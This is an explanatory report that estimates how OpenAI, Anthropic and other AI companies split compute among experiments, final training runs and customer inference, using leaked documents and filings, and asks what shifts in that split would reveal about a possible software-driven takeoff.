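# How AI companies divide their compute among experiments, training and inference, and what a shift would say about takeoff

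## What AI companies use compute for, and why the split bears on takeoff

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy it to build large language models and sell access to them. Anthropic disclosed compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Some of that compute answers customers' requests. Most of the rest goes into making the next model: trial runs, the run that produces the model itself and, increasingly, AI systems that write code and do research inside the company. How a company divides its chips among these uses bears on the open question of whether AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do the research themselves.

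Analysts measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs), chip-hours or dollars. These units do not convert cleanly, because chips rarely run at peak speed. A chip's *utilisation* is the share of its peak speed that it achieves on a given workload. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, assume utilisation of roughly 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training. Utilisation tends to be lower in experiments than in big planned runs, because chips idle between jobs, jobs crash and engineers stop to debug. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on well-planned training, so the split between the two depends on whether it is measured in dollars or operations.

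### From idea to product

The large companies publish little about how they build a model. The Olmo 3 family of language models is a usable guide, though at a far smaller scale, because its non-profit developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a great deal about how it builds models.

Work starts with an idea, such as a new mix of training text. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the labour roughly between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get chips, while the engineers write the code, fix bugs and keep the runs from crashing. The first test of an idea, called an ablation, takes little compute. Researchers train a small model with one ingredient changed or removed and compare it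 with the unchanged version. A heading in *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, reads "Every big model starts with a small ablation." If the idea helps a small model, the team runs scaling experiments, which test it on several larger models to see whether the gain survives and to project it to a size that would take too much compute to try.

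All of this is *experiment compute*, meaning compute used to try out ideas, at any scale, before or apart from the run that makes the released model. Some experiments are large. For example, a company may train a model, dislike the result and never release it.

Developers also use compute to produce training data. Much training text is now synthetic, meaning that other models write it, including practice problems, solutions and explanations. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer. Frontier uses an older AMD chip, so these hours can't be meaningfully added to the Nvidia chip-hours that follow.

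The *final training run* is the run that directly produces a released model, and it includes both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, this took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour). A short extension of about a day then taught the model to handle longer documents. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took about nine days, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the project's technical report. This stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. All the final runs in the Olmo 3 family took 1.49 million GPU-hours, while the development work around them took 6.85 million. Estimates for commercial companies also give final runs the smaller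 share.

Teams test their models throughout development. Budgets rarely list evaluation separately, but it can use a significant share of compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) puts evaluation at 7.2 percent of all compute for Moshi, a speech model, and the quicker checks during training at another 2.8 percent. Together, these would take a single GPU more than 35 years.

*Development compute*, which many sources call R&D compute, covers experiments, data generation, final training runs and the company's own research agents. Inference is running a finished model. *Customer inference* serves users outside the company, whether or not they pay. *Internal inference* is use within the company, mainly by agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own, writing code, launching jobs and reading the results. A dollar figure for internal inference can be either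 what the chips cost the company or the *list-price value*, which is the higher amount a customer would have paid for the same use at published prices.

### Where the categories blur

A large part of a reinforcement learning run consists of generating text, as in serving a customer, because the model has to make attempts before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu treat reinforcement learning as inference-heavy and assume a lower utilisation for it than for pretraining. Sorting chip-hours by the type of calculation would put much of it under inference. But a question about research depends on what the compute is for, so reinforcement learning should count as training.

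Even a run's purpose can be unclear until afterwards. The Olmo 3 team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because the theory of reinforcement learning gives little guidance on which will work. After the first release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 113,000 GPU-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1. When the runs started, nobody could have known which one would become part of a released model and which would turn out to be experiments.

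Agents blur these categories further, and here the confusion matters most. An agent that writes the code for an experiment is using inference for development. When it launches the experiment, the same research task also uses experiment compute. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a leading AI company used internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models train. That work could count as either internal inference or data generation. They also describe models that filter training data and grade other models' answers at massive scale, which is inference in the middle of training. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to report compute by activity, but they concede that companies with different workflows may classify the same activity differently. A difference of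 a few percentage points between two companies may therefore reflect only how they classify their compute.

### The dispute about takeoff

A *software-driven takeoff* is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI software, without a matching speed-up in chip supply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue for taking this possibility seriously. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

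The argument is that once AI systems are good enough to do AI research, a company can expand its research workforce by running many copies of them. That workforce finds better algorithms, which make the next systems better researchers and let the same chips run more of them, and this leads to further improvements. The cycle doesn't have to wait for new hardware, which takes years of manufacturing and construction, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its compute.

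Sceptics reply that ideas have to be tested, and that tests need compute, which does not grow with the number of researchers. A company with a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips would have many more ideas but could run no more experiments than before. It could probably run fewer, because the new researchers would be AI programs using chips that could have run tests. Past some point, an extra researcher would only be waiting for compute.

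Those who expect a takeoff accept that experiments have to wait for compute. They argue that better researchers would choose their tests better, learn more from each one and find ways to run them with less compute. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and more research might improve the predictions. Sceptics answer that some ideas can only be shown to work at full size, and that full size keeps growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, trace the disagreement to whether progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models or whether small ones are enough. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, to measure how easily one input (here research labour) can replace another (experiment compute). When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, however much of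 the other a company adds.

Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They also use a thought experiment to argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth of their researchers, so a large increase should matter too. But a sceptic can accept the slowdown without accepting the speedup, because losing researchers would leave many chips without useful work, while adding researchers to a cluster that is already full would not increase the compute in use.

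There are other grounds for doubt besides compute. Good ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, some research tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however many researchers are available. Evidence may not bring the camps together either. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away the other's data. One side could dismiss an apparent bottleneck as a problem that better tools would soon remove, and the other could dismiss signs of spreading automation as only the easy tasks going first.

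### Why the split is evidence

The direct way to settle the argument would be to give some research teams far more researchers and others far more chips, then compare the results. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies run a similar experiment with random assignment, but admit that it would be expensive. Outsiders cannot run such an experiment, but they can sometimes see how the companies spend their money.

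The split is informative because companies could divide their compute differently. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customers want more than it can supply. So each hour Anthropic uses those chips for research is an hour it could have sold. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported for Semafor that Anthropic used part of a giant Amazon cluster for training runs in the evening and paused them during the day, when customer traffic rose. Anthropic has to order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its total compute may reflect an old forecast, but it can still choose how to divide the capacity that has arrived.

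Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, because people's choices show what they value. Cunningham and colleagues make it precise. If a company spends its research budget to get the most research for the money, the share it spends on each input matches how strongly research responds to a small increase in that input. For example, if experiments take 60 percent of the budget, 1 percent more experiment compute should add about 0.6 percent to the company's research effort. If the company spends badly, the shares won't match these responses, but its choices still reflect what its managers believe about the value of each input.

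A company that puts most of its research budget into experiments evidently finds them valuable with its current mix of people and AI systems. A sceptic will take that as proof that research cannot do without experiments. Someone who expects a takeoff will say that the company has not yet had AI researchers worth buying instead. The current level of spending is consistent with both views because it only reflects the value of a little more or less of each input today, while the dispute is about what happens when research labour becomes a hundred times more plentiful.

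As AI systems take over more of the research, companies can buy research labour in the form of inference, and how they shift their budgets shows what that labour is worth to them and what they still need alongside it. Cunningham and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could now be 2 percent or 50. Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the evidence lists "No data available" for the share of research spending that goes to internal inference.

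Theory has not filled the gap either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models the feedback loop formally, leaves to future work how compute is divided among its different roles in research. Chan, Winter and colleagues ask governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

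For now, anyone estimating the split has to work from partial figures. The published totals combine research with serving customers, so the first step is to separate those two. The second is to divide development compute into final training runs and experiments. The third is to separate the compute that runs AI systems that do research from the compute used by their experiments, which is where the data are thinnest. The resulting estimates help in judging whether experiment compute limits progress, and that judgement leads to a prediction about which way the split would move if a software-driven takeoff began. Any shift that does appear then has to be checked for other causes, since a price cut, a more efficient model or a surge of new customers can also change the split.

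## Separating research from serving customers in OpenAI's figures

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's compute bill comes from documents that the company prepared for investors and that journalists later saw. The first useful set dates from September 2024, when OpenAI was raising money. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) relayed the New York Times's findings from these documents in Fortune. *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024) reported further projections in The Information, a technology news site.

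### Rebuilding the 2024 split

Epoch AI took three figures for 2024 from the press reports: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years". All three are rental costs. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips that year, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used.

The research figure needs adjusting because it is amortised, meaning the cost is spread over several years in the accounts. If a company pays $2 billion for something and amortises it over two years, it records $1 billion this year and $1 billion next year, even though it has already spent all the money. An analyst would need to know the number of years to work out from the $1 billion research figure what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and "multiple" could mean two or five.

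Epoch AI assumed two. That gives $2 billion of research compute and, with the $3 billion for training, $5 billion of development compute. Adding the $1.8 billion for inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, of which development takes 74 percent. Other periods give other answers:

| Amortisation period | Research compute | Development compute | Development's share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
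| 1 year | $1 billion | $4 billion | 69% |
| 2 years | $2 billion | $5 billion | 74% |
| 3 years | $3 billion | $6 billion | 77% |
| 4 years | $4 billion | $7 billion | 80% |

The share is fairly reliable, since no plausible period brings it near half. The dollar amount is much less reliable, which matters for measuring growth. If OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on development compute in 2025, as a later estimate suggests, then that spending either doubled in a year or rose by less than a fifth, depending on which row is used.

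Every row also assumes that the whole $1 billion came from compute that OpenAI used in 2024. If the company was still amortising research compute from 2023, part of the charge was for compute used that year. For example, if research spending tripled between the two years, roughly as OpenAI's total capacity did, it could have been $0.5 billion in 2023 and $1.5 billion in 2024. A two-year schedule would charge half of each amount to 2024, which gives the same $1 billion. Development compute would then be $4.5 billion, or 71 percent of the total.

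It is odd that the documents amortise research compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that companies typically amortise GPUs over several years, but OpenAI was renting its GPUs. A footnote in Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* suggests another reading. The documents' projected profit for 2026 seemed to rest on spreading the cost of training over several years, although OpenAI would need the cash upfront. Weinberg's analysis of OpenAI's documents instead put the company's loss that year at up to $14 billion. If OpenAI treated model development as a long-lived asset, the $3 billion for training might also be an amortised charge, and actual spending would be higher than the table shows. This is a guess, because the press reports mention amortisation only for research.

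### What the 2024 figures leave out or blur

The documents date from September, so their figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. Epoch AI checked the total against other evidence and found it about right. OpenAI took in around $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50 percent.

Later reports make the inference figure look low. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays another set of documents seen by The Information, gives an adjusted gross margin of 40 percent for 2024. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so on $3.7 billion of revenue this implies about $2.2 billion of serving costs. The Information has also reported $2.4 billion for "inference compute and hosting". Using $2.4 billion instead of $1.8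 billion, with Epoch AI's $5 billion for development, lowers the development share from 74 to 68 percent. The choice of amortisation period changes the share by about as much.

The figures leave out all of Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models, which Microsoft licenses for products such as its Copilot assistant and pays to run itself. Epoch AI thinks this use was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own. An estimate of all the compute used to run OpenAI's models would need to include it, but it is right to leave it out when studying how OpenAI chooses to divide its own chips.

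Prices are another problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* notes that Microsoft appeared to be offsetting some cloud costs against its investment through credits. OpenAI burned only $340 million in the first half of 2024, so credits or customers' payments probably covered most of its compute, which cost several billion dollars a year. A dollar of credit is worth less than a dollar of cash because OpenAI could spend it only with Microsoft.

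Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research". Its forecasts also list the two separately, with $10 billion for training and $5 billion for research in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that most of the combined $5 billion for 2024 went to work other than final training runs. That leaves less than $2.5 billion for final runs, so the $3 billion listed as "training" must include some experiments. Epoch AI therefore adds the two lines together, and only the sum is usable here.

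### Two accounts of 2025

In September 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending on development compute that year was about $9 billion, based on The Information's reports of OpenAI's projections. After the year ended, Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) put the figure at $8.3 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's inference spending from its margin. OpenAI reportedly kept 33 percent of its $13.1 billion revenue after paying for inference, so inference cost the other 67 percent, or about $8.8 billion. That covers free ChatGPT users as well as paying customers. The Information reported that about $4.5 billion of the inference bill went on paying users, which leaves around $4 billion for free users. Sevilla and colleagues raised their initial inference estimate in March 2026, after new information and comments from people familiar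 with the matter.

By these figures, OpenAI spent $17.1 billion on compute in 2025, 49 percent of it on development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also reports a roughly even split for 2025, and a higher development share in 2024. A fall in that share from about three-quarters to about half in one year would be a large shift.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in June 2026, cast doubt on the size of that shift. Zitron, who saw the documents and had the Financial Times verify them independently, first reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Some later coverage, including *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), attributes the same totals to the Financial Times.

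The accounts sort costs by the function they serve, and the figures that Zitron published include no line for compute. What they do include is how much OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest cloud supplier in earlier years, under each heading:

| Heading | 2024, all costs | 2025, all costs | 2025, paid to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
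| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $12.48 billion | $34 billion | $17.2 billion |

Zitron believes the $10.59 billion "most likely" paid for training models. TechSpot interprets the research heading similarly and thinks the rise in cost of revenue probably reflects growing inference costs. Both interpretations are sensible, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

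If these figures are right, Epoch AI's estimate of development compute is too low. Sevilla and colleagues allow $8.3 billion for all suppliers, which is $2.3 billion less than OpenAI paid Microsoft alone for research. Adding their separate allowance of $600 million for networking and similar costs closes only part of the gap.

Research also makes up a larger share of the payments to Microsoft, at 62 percent, than development does in Epoch AI's estimate, at 49 percent. The two totals are almost the same, at $17.2 billion and $17.1 billion, but this is probably a coincidence. By 2025 OpenAI was also renting from several other companies, whose bills are not in the Microsoft column, and some of what it paid Microsoft may not have been for compute. OpenAI has been paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue under an old agreement, and Sevilla and colleagues say this would ordinarily be counted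 as cost of revenue. Twenty percent of 2025 revenue is about $2.6 billion. If the $6.05 billion includes that sum, research makes up 73 percent of the remaining payments.

### Where the free users went

Most of the remaining difficulty in separating research from serving customers comes from ChatGPT's free users. The inference estimate of $8.8 billion is larger than the entire cost of revenue, $7.5 billion. If both numbers are right, OpenAI booked at least $1.3 billion of inference under some other heading.

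The cost of free users' inference is most likely to be under sales and marketing, because a free chatbot is OpenAI's main advertisement for the paid one. Sevilla and colleagues suspected this before the accounts leaked. The Information had reported sales and marketing spending of $300 million for all of 2024 and then $2 billion for just the first half of 2025, and they thought the jump might be because only the later figure included free users' inference. Sales and marketing also grew fivefold in the audited accounts. But OpenAI paid Microsoft only $0.53 billion under that heading, so if it includes about $4 billion of free use, most of that use ran on other companies' chips. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, gives a lower estimate for free use, about $2.9 billion, and treats it as part of the 33 percent margin.

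The audited accounts cover both years, so they allow a like-for-like comparison. Research and development fell only slightly, from 75 percent of combined spending on research and development and cost of revenue in 2024 to 72 percent in 2025. Counting all sales and marketing spending as inference for free users, which overstates that inference, gives 68 percent and 59 percent. Neither pair measures compute alone, since the research heading includes researchers' pay, and OpenAI awarded its staff $6 billion in stock in 2025. Still, some of the drop from 74 to 49 percent may come from the change of source, since it compares a projection from one set of leaked documents with an estimate built from another. OpenAI's development share very probably fell in 2025, but the fall could be anywhere from a few percentage points to twenty-five.

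The accounts also allow a rough test of the amortisation period. If OpenAI booked research compute in the year it used it, development compute for 2024 has to fit within the $7.81 billion reported for research, along with pay and data. A four-year period would put compute at $7 billion and leave only $0.8 billion for everything else. Company-wide salaries were about $700 million that year, before stock awards, which were among OpenAI's largest expenses. Four years therefore looks too long. A two-year period would leave $2.8 billion, which is comfortably enough. The test doesn't work if the accounts amortise compute as the investor documents did, because the research figure would then include only part of what OpenAI spent.

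Another leak, published earlier, is hard to reconcile with these figures. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, an article in Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, puts OpenAI's inference bill with Microsoft's cloud, Azure, at $5.02 billion for the first half of 2025. Other reports had put cost of revenue for those six months at $2.5 billion. The audited accounts later showed $6.05 billion paid to Microsoft under cost of revenue for the entire year. If the whole Azure inference bill were cost of revenue, only about $1 billion would be left for the second half, when OpenAI had far more revenue. Azure may label work by the type of calculation, while OpenAI books it by purpose. Generating synthetic data or running reinforcement learning would then count as inference on Microsoft's bill and as research in OpenAI's accounts. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain such a gap,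 and it would mean that Azure's labels overstate what OpenAI spends on serving customers.

### Dollars and gigawatts

OpenAI has published one series on its compute, measured in electrical power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives capacity of 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion over the same years. Friar argues that more compute would have brought in more customers and revenue then. If so, OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave up sales whenever it kept chips for research. But Friar was also making the case for buying more compute, and the fact that compute and revenue rose together doesn't show which caused the other.

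Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, a dataset launched in September 2026, converts such figures into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. It covers five developers and combines their power disclosures with financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of data centres. It estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the 2025 figure. Google DeepMind is second at 1.58 million, but its range is wide enough that it could be first. Anthropic has 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. These numbers count each company's research, training and inference together.

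How much OpenAI's compute grew in 2025 depends heavily on the unit. Spending rose about 2.5-fold on Epoch AI's estimates, power about threefold and H100-equivalents 4.5-fold. The figures differ partly because newer chips do more computing per watt and per dollar of rent. The power and chip figures are also for the end of each year, while the spending figures cover the whole year.

OpenAI's researchers could have gained far more compute even as their share of it shrank. If development had 74 percent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024 and 49 percent a year later, in line with its share of spending, the number used for development would still have tripled, from about 285,000 H100-equivalents to about 850,000.

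The share of dollars may not match the share of chips, however. Friar says that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines, so a dollar of inference could buy more hardware than a dollar of training. But The Decoder reports that demand for ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services exceeded expectations in 2025, and that the company had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices. Inference costs quadrupled that year, partly because of those higher prices, and to that extent inference's share of the budget overstates its share of the computing.

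### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The only available split comes from a forecast from the first quarter of 2026, reported by The Decoder. At the time, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. It expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training.

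That makes training about two-thirds of the total. For 2026 alone, $32 billion out of $50 billion is 64 percent, although the two numbers come from different sources. We can check this against revenue, which the same forecast puts at $30 billion in 2026, with future gross margins of 52 to 67 percent. At a 52 percent margin, serving customers would cost $14.4 billion. Training and serving together would then cost about $46 billion, which is close to the $50 billion commitment. Training would make up 69 percent of that $46 billion.

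So OpenAI was planning for development to regain much of the share that it lost in 2025 by Epoch AI's figures. That may not happen. OpenAI aimed for a 46 percent margin in 2025 and got 33 percent. Revenue was within $100 million of its forecast, so serving customers must have cost about $1.8 billion more than planned. If OpenAI underestimates that cost again, inference will take a larger share in 2026 than forecast. It is also unclear whether "training" in this forecast includes the "research" that the 2024 documents listed separately. If it doesn't, the planned development share is even higher.

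Forecasts of OpenAI's total compute spending have grown so fast that they are a poor guide to anything beyond the next year. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a projection of more than $150 billion from 2025 through 2030. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that the total could approach $600 billion by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. In July, Hess (2026) wrote that the figure had reportedly risen to $750 billion, and a company presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026).

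The latest figure is the $856 billion in that presentation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes it as spending on computing resources and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, against $840 billion of revenue, and gives no split between research and customers. Because "infrastructure" may include buildings and power equipment, subtracting the earlier $440 billion for training would not reliably give the amount for inference. The presentation also raised expected revenue for 2026 from $30 billion to $36 billion, which suggests OpenAI will have more customers to serve than in the last forecast that gave a split.

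### OpenAI's compute by year

| Year | Figure | Kind of source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | Company disclosure (Friar) | Capacity for all uses |
| 2024 | $3 billion and $1 billion | Press reports of investor documents, last quarter projected | Training compute, and the amortised charge for research compute |
| 2024 | About $5 billion | Estimate (Epoch AI) | Development compute, with two-year amortisation |
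| 2024 | $1.8 billion or $2.4 billion | Press reports | Inference compute; the higher figure includes hosting |
| 2024 | $7.81 billion and $2.65 billion | Leaked audited accounts (Zitron) | All research and development costs, including pay, and cost of revenue |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | Company disclosure (Friar) | Capacity for all uses |
| 2025 | About $9 billion | Estimate from reported projections (Epoch AI) | Development compute |
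| 2025 | $8.3 billion | Estimate (Sevilla and colleagues) | Development compute |
| 2025 | About $8.8 billion | Estimate from a reported margin (Sevilla and colleagues) | Inference for paying and free users |
| 2025 | $19.18 billion and $7.5 billion | Leaked audited accounts (Zitron) | All research and development costs, including pay, and cost of revenue |
| 2025 | $10.59 billion and $6.05 billion | Leaked audited accounts (Zitron) | Payments to Microsoft under those two headings |
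| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | Company disclosure (Friar) | Capacity for all uses |
| 2026 | About $50 billion | Company commitment, as given by Epoch AI | All compute |
| 2026 | $32 billion | Press report of a company forecast (The Decoder) | Training |
| 2027 | About $65 billion | Press report of a company forecast (The Decoder) | Training |
| Through 2030 | $665 billion, nearly $440 billion of it for training | Press report of a company forecast (The Decoder) | Training and running models |
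| 2026 to 2030 | $856 billion | Press report of a company presentation (Tom's Hardware) | Compute and infrastructure, with no split |

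## Separating research from serving customers at Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic's accounts include a total for compute, unlike the published versions of OpenAI's leaked accounts. Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, and added results through September on 2 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* calls the filing the clearest view yet of how companies pay for the most advanced models. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between research and customers, so outsiders must infer the split from where the costs appear in its accounts.

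### From three headings to a split

Anthropic's compute costs appear under three headings. Cost of revenue is what the company spends to run its Claude models for paying customers. Research and development covers training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing is mostly fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. The compute under this heading presumably provides free access, as it probably does at OpenAI.

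Tom's Hardware starts from the total and subtracts what could have gone to customers:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
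| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Share for training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

The customers' share is an upper bound because the calculation treats all cost of revenue as compute. If Anthropic also books support staff or payment fees there, serving customers used less. The figure for free access is also an upper bound. For 2025 it is almost all of the $120 million that Hindustan Times gives for sales, marketing and partnership costs, and some of that money must have gone to ordinary marketing. The research figures are what remains after subtracting these two upper bounds from a known total, so they are minimums, as long as no significant compute is booked under a fourth heading, such as general administration.

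The remainder is slightly broader than development compute. It also includes any use of Claude by Anthropic's lawyers and accountants, which the accounts don't separate from use by research agents.

Anthropic very probably shifted compute towards development between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The figures for development's share are lower bounds, so they don't prove a rise, and the true share in 2025 could have been far above 51 percent. But for customers' share to have been 27 percent in both years, about 40 percent of cost of revenue would have had to be something other than compute in 2025, and none of it in 2026, which would be odd. OpenAI's development share very probably fell between 2024 and 2025, so the two companies' splits have recently moved in opposite directions.

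Anthropic did this without serving fewer customers. Its revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years while its cost of revenue grew only 2.3-fold, so the cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15. At 88 cents, serving the customers of early 2026 would have cost about $14 billion, well over the entire compute bill. More efficient models probably explain part of the fall, and a shift towards customers who pay more per unit of computing may explain some of it. A chip shortage may also have contributed, because Anthropic could not spend money serving customers for whom it had no chips.

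### The third quarter

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute from July to September 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm. Combining the filed totals with the growth rates and ratios in press accounts gives approximate figures for every quarter since the start of 2025:

| Quarter | Compute | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
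|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | $0.37 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | $0.79 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | $1.38 billion | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.92 billion | $2.04 billion | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $3.39 billion | $4.73 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.56 billion | $11.56 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $9.86 billion | $16.96 billion | $1.72 |

Compute spending rose 78 percent in the latest quarter, while revenue rose 47 percent. Anthropic attributes the weaker margin mainly to $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. Price cuts played a smaller part. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and adding that back would raise the last ratio only to $1.78.

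Spending grew faster than the number of chips because short-term compute has a higher price. Anthropic doesn't disclose the premium, but if it was 50 percent, the $5 billion bought as much compute as $3.3 billion would have under a long contract. At long-contract prices, the quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion, which is 48 percent more than the second quarter's instead of 78 percent more. This assumes that the second quarter included no short-term compute, which is unlikely to be quite true.

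Press coverage of the amendment gives the total but not its division among the three headings, so serving's share could fall anywhere in a wide range. If serving still cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, it took about $2.5 billion, or a quarter of the compute. If the $5 billion went entirely to serving customers, serving took at least half. Knowing why Anthropic bought the extra capacity would not settle the share either, because in a shared pool, using rented chips to answer customers' requests can free other chips for training.

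### Testing the leaks

Before the filing, anyone studying Anthropic's compute had to rely on leaks, as anyone studying OpenAI's still does. The filing shows how accurate the Anthropic leaks were.

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate a 2025 compute budget of $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion (60 percent) for development and $2.7 billion for inference. The Wall Street Journal later reported an actual total of $7.3 billion from a draft of the prospectus, in a passage quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi. Epoch AI's total was about 7 percent too low, a small error for a private company's budget. Its revenue estimate was closer, at $4.5 billion compared with $4.6 billion in the filing.

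The split depends on what the missing half a billion dollars paid for. Development's share was 63 percent if all of it went to development and 56 percent if all of it went to serving customers, and the filing is compatible with either. Subtracting the first-half cost of revenue from the leaked inference figure leaves $1.7 billion for inference in the second half of 2025, or 34 percent of that half-year's compute. That falls between the ceilings for the periods before and after, which are 44 percent and 27 percent. Adding the missing money to inference would raise the second-half share to 44 percent, which would mean that Anthropic's move towards development came almost entirely in 2026.

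In another leak, Zitron obtained Anthropic's bills from Amazon's cloud service. OSNews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes his figures, which show that Anthropic paid Amazon $2.66 billion from January to September 2025, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. The filed revenue was $2.545 billion, almost exactly the estimate. Filed compute spending was $4.38 billion, which leaves about $1.7 billion for Google and other suppliers. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* had noted that the figures excluded Google's cloud and included everything Anthropic bought from Amazon, including storage and databases. The leaked and filed numbers are consistent, though the leak records cash paid and the filing records expenses, which can fall in different months.

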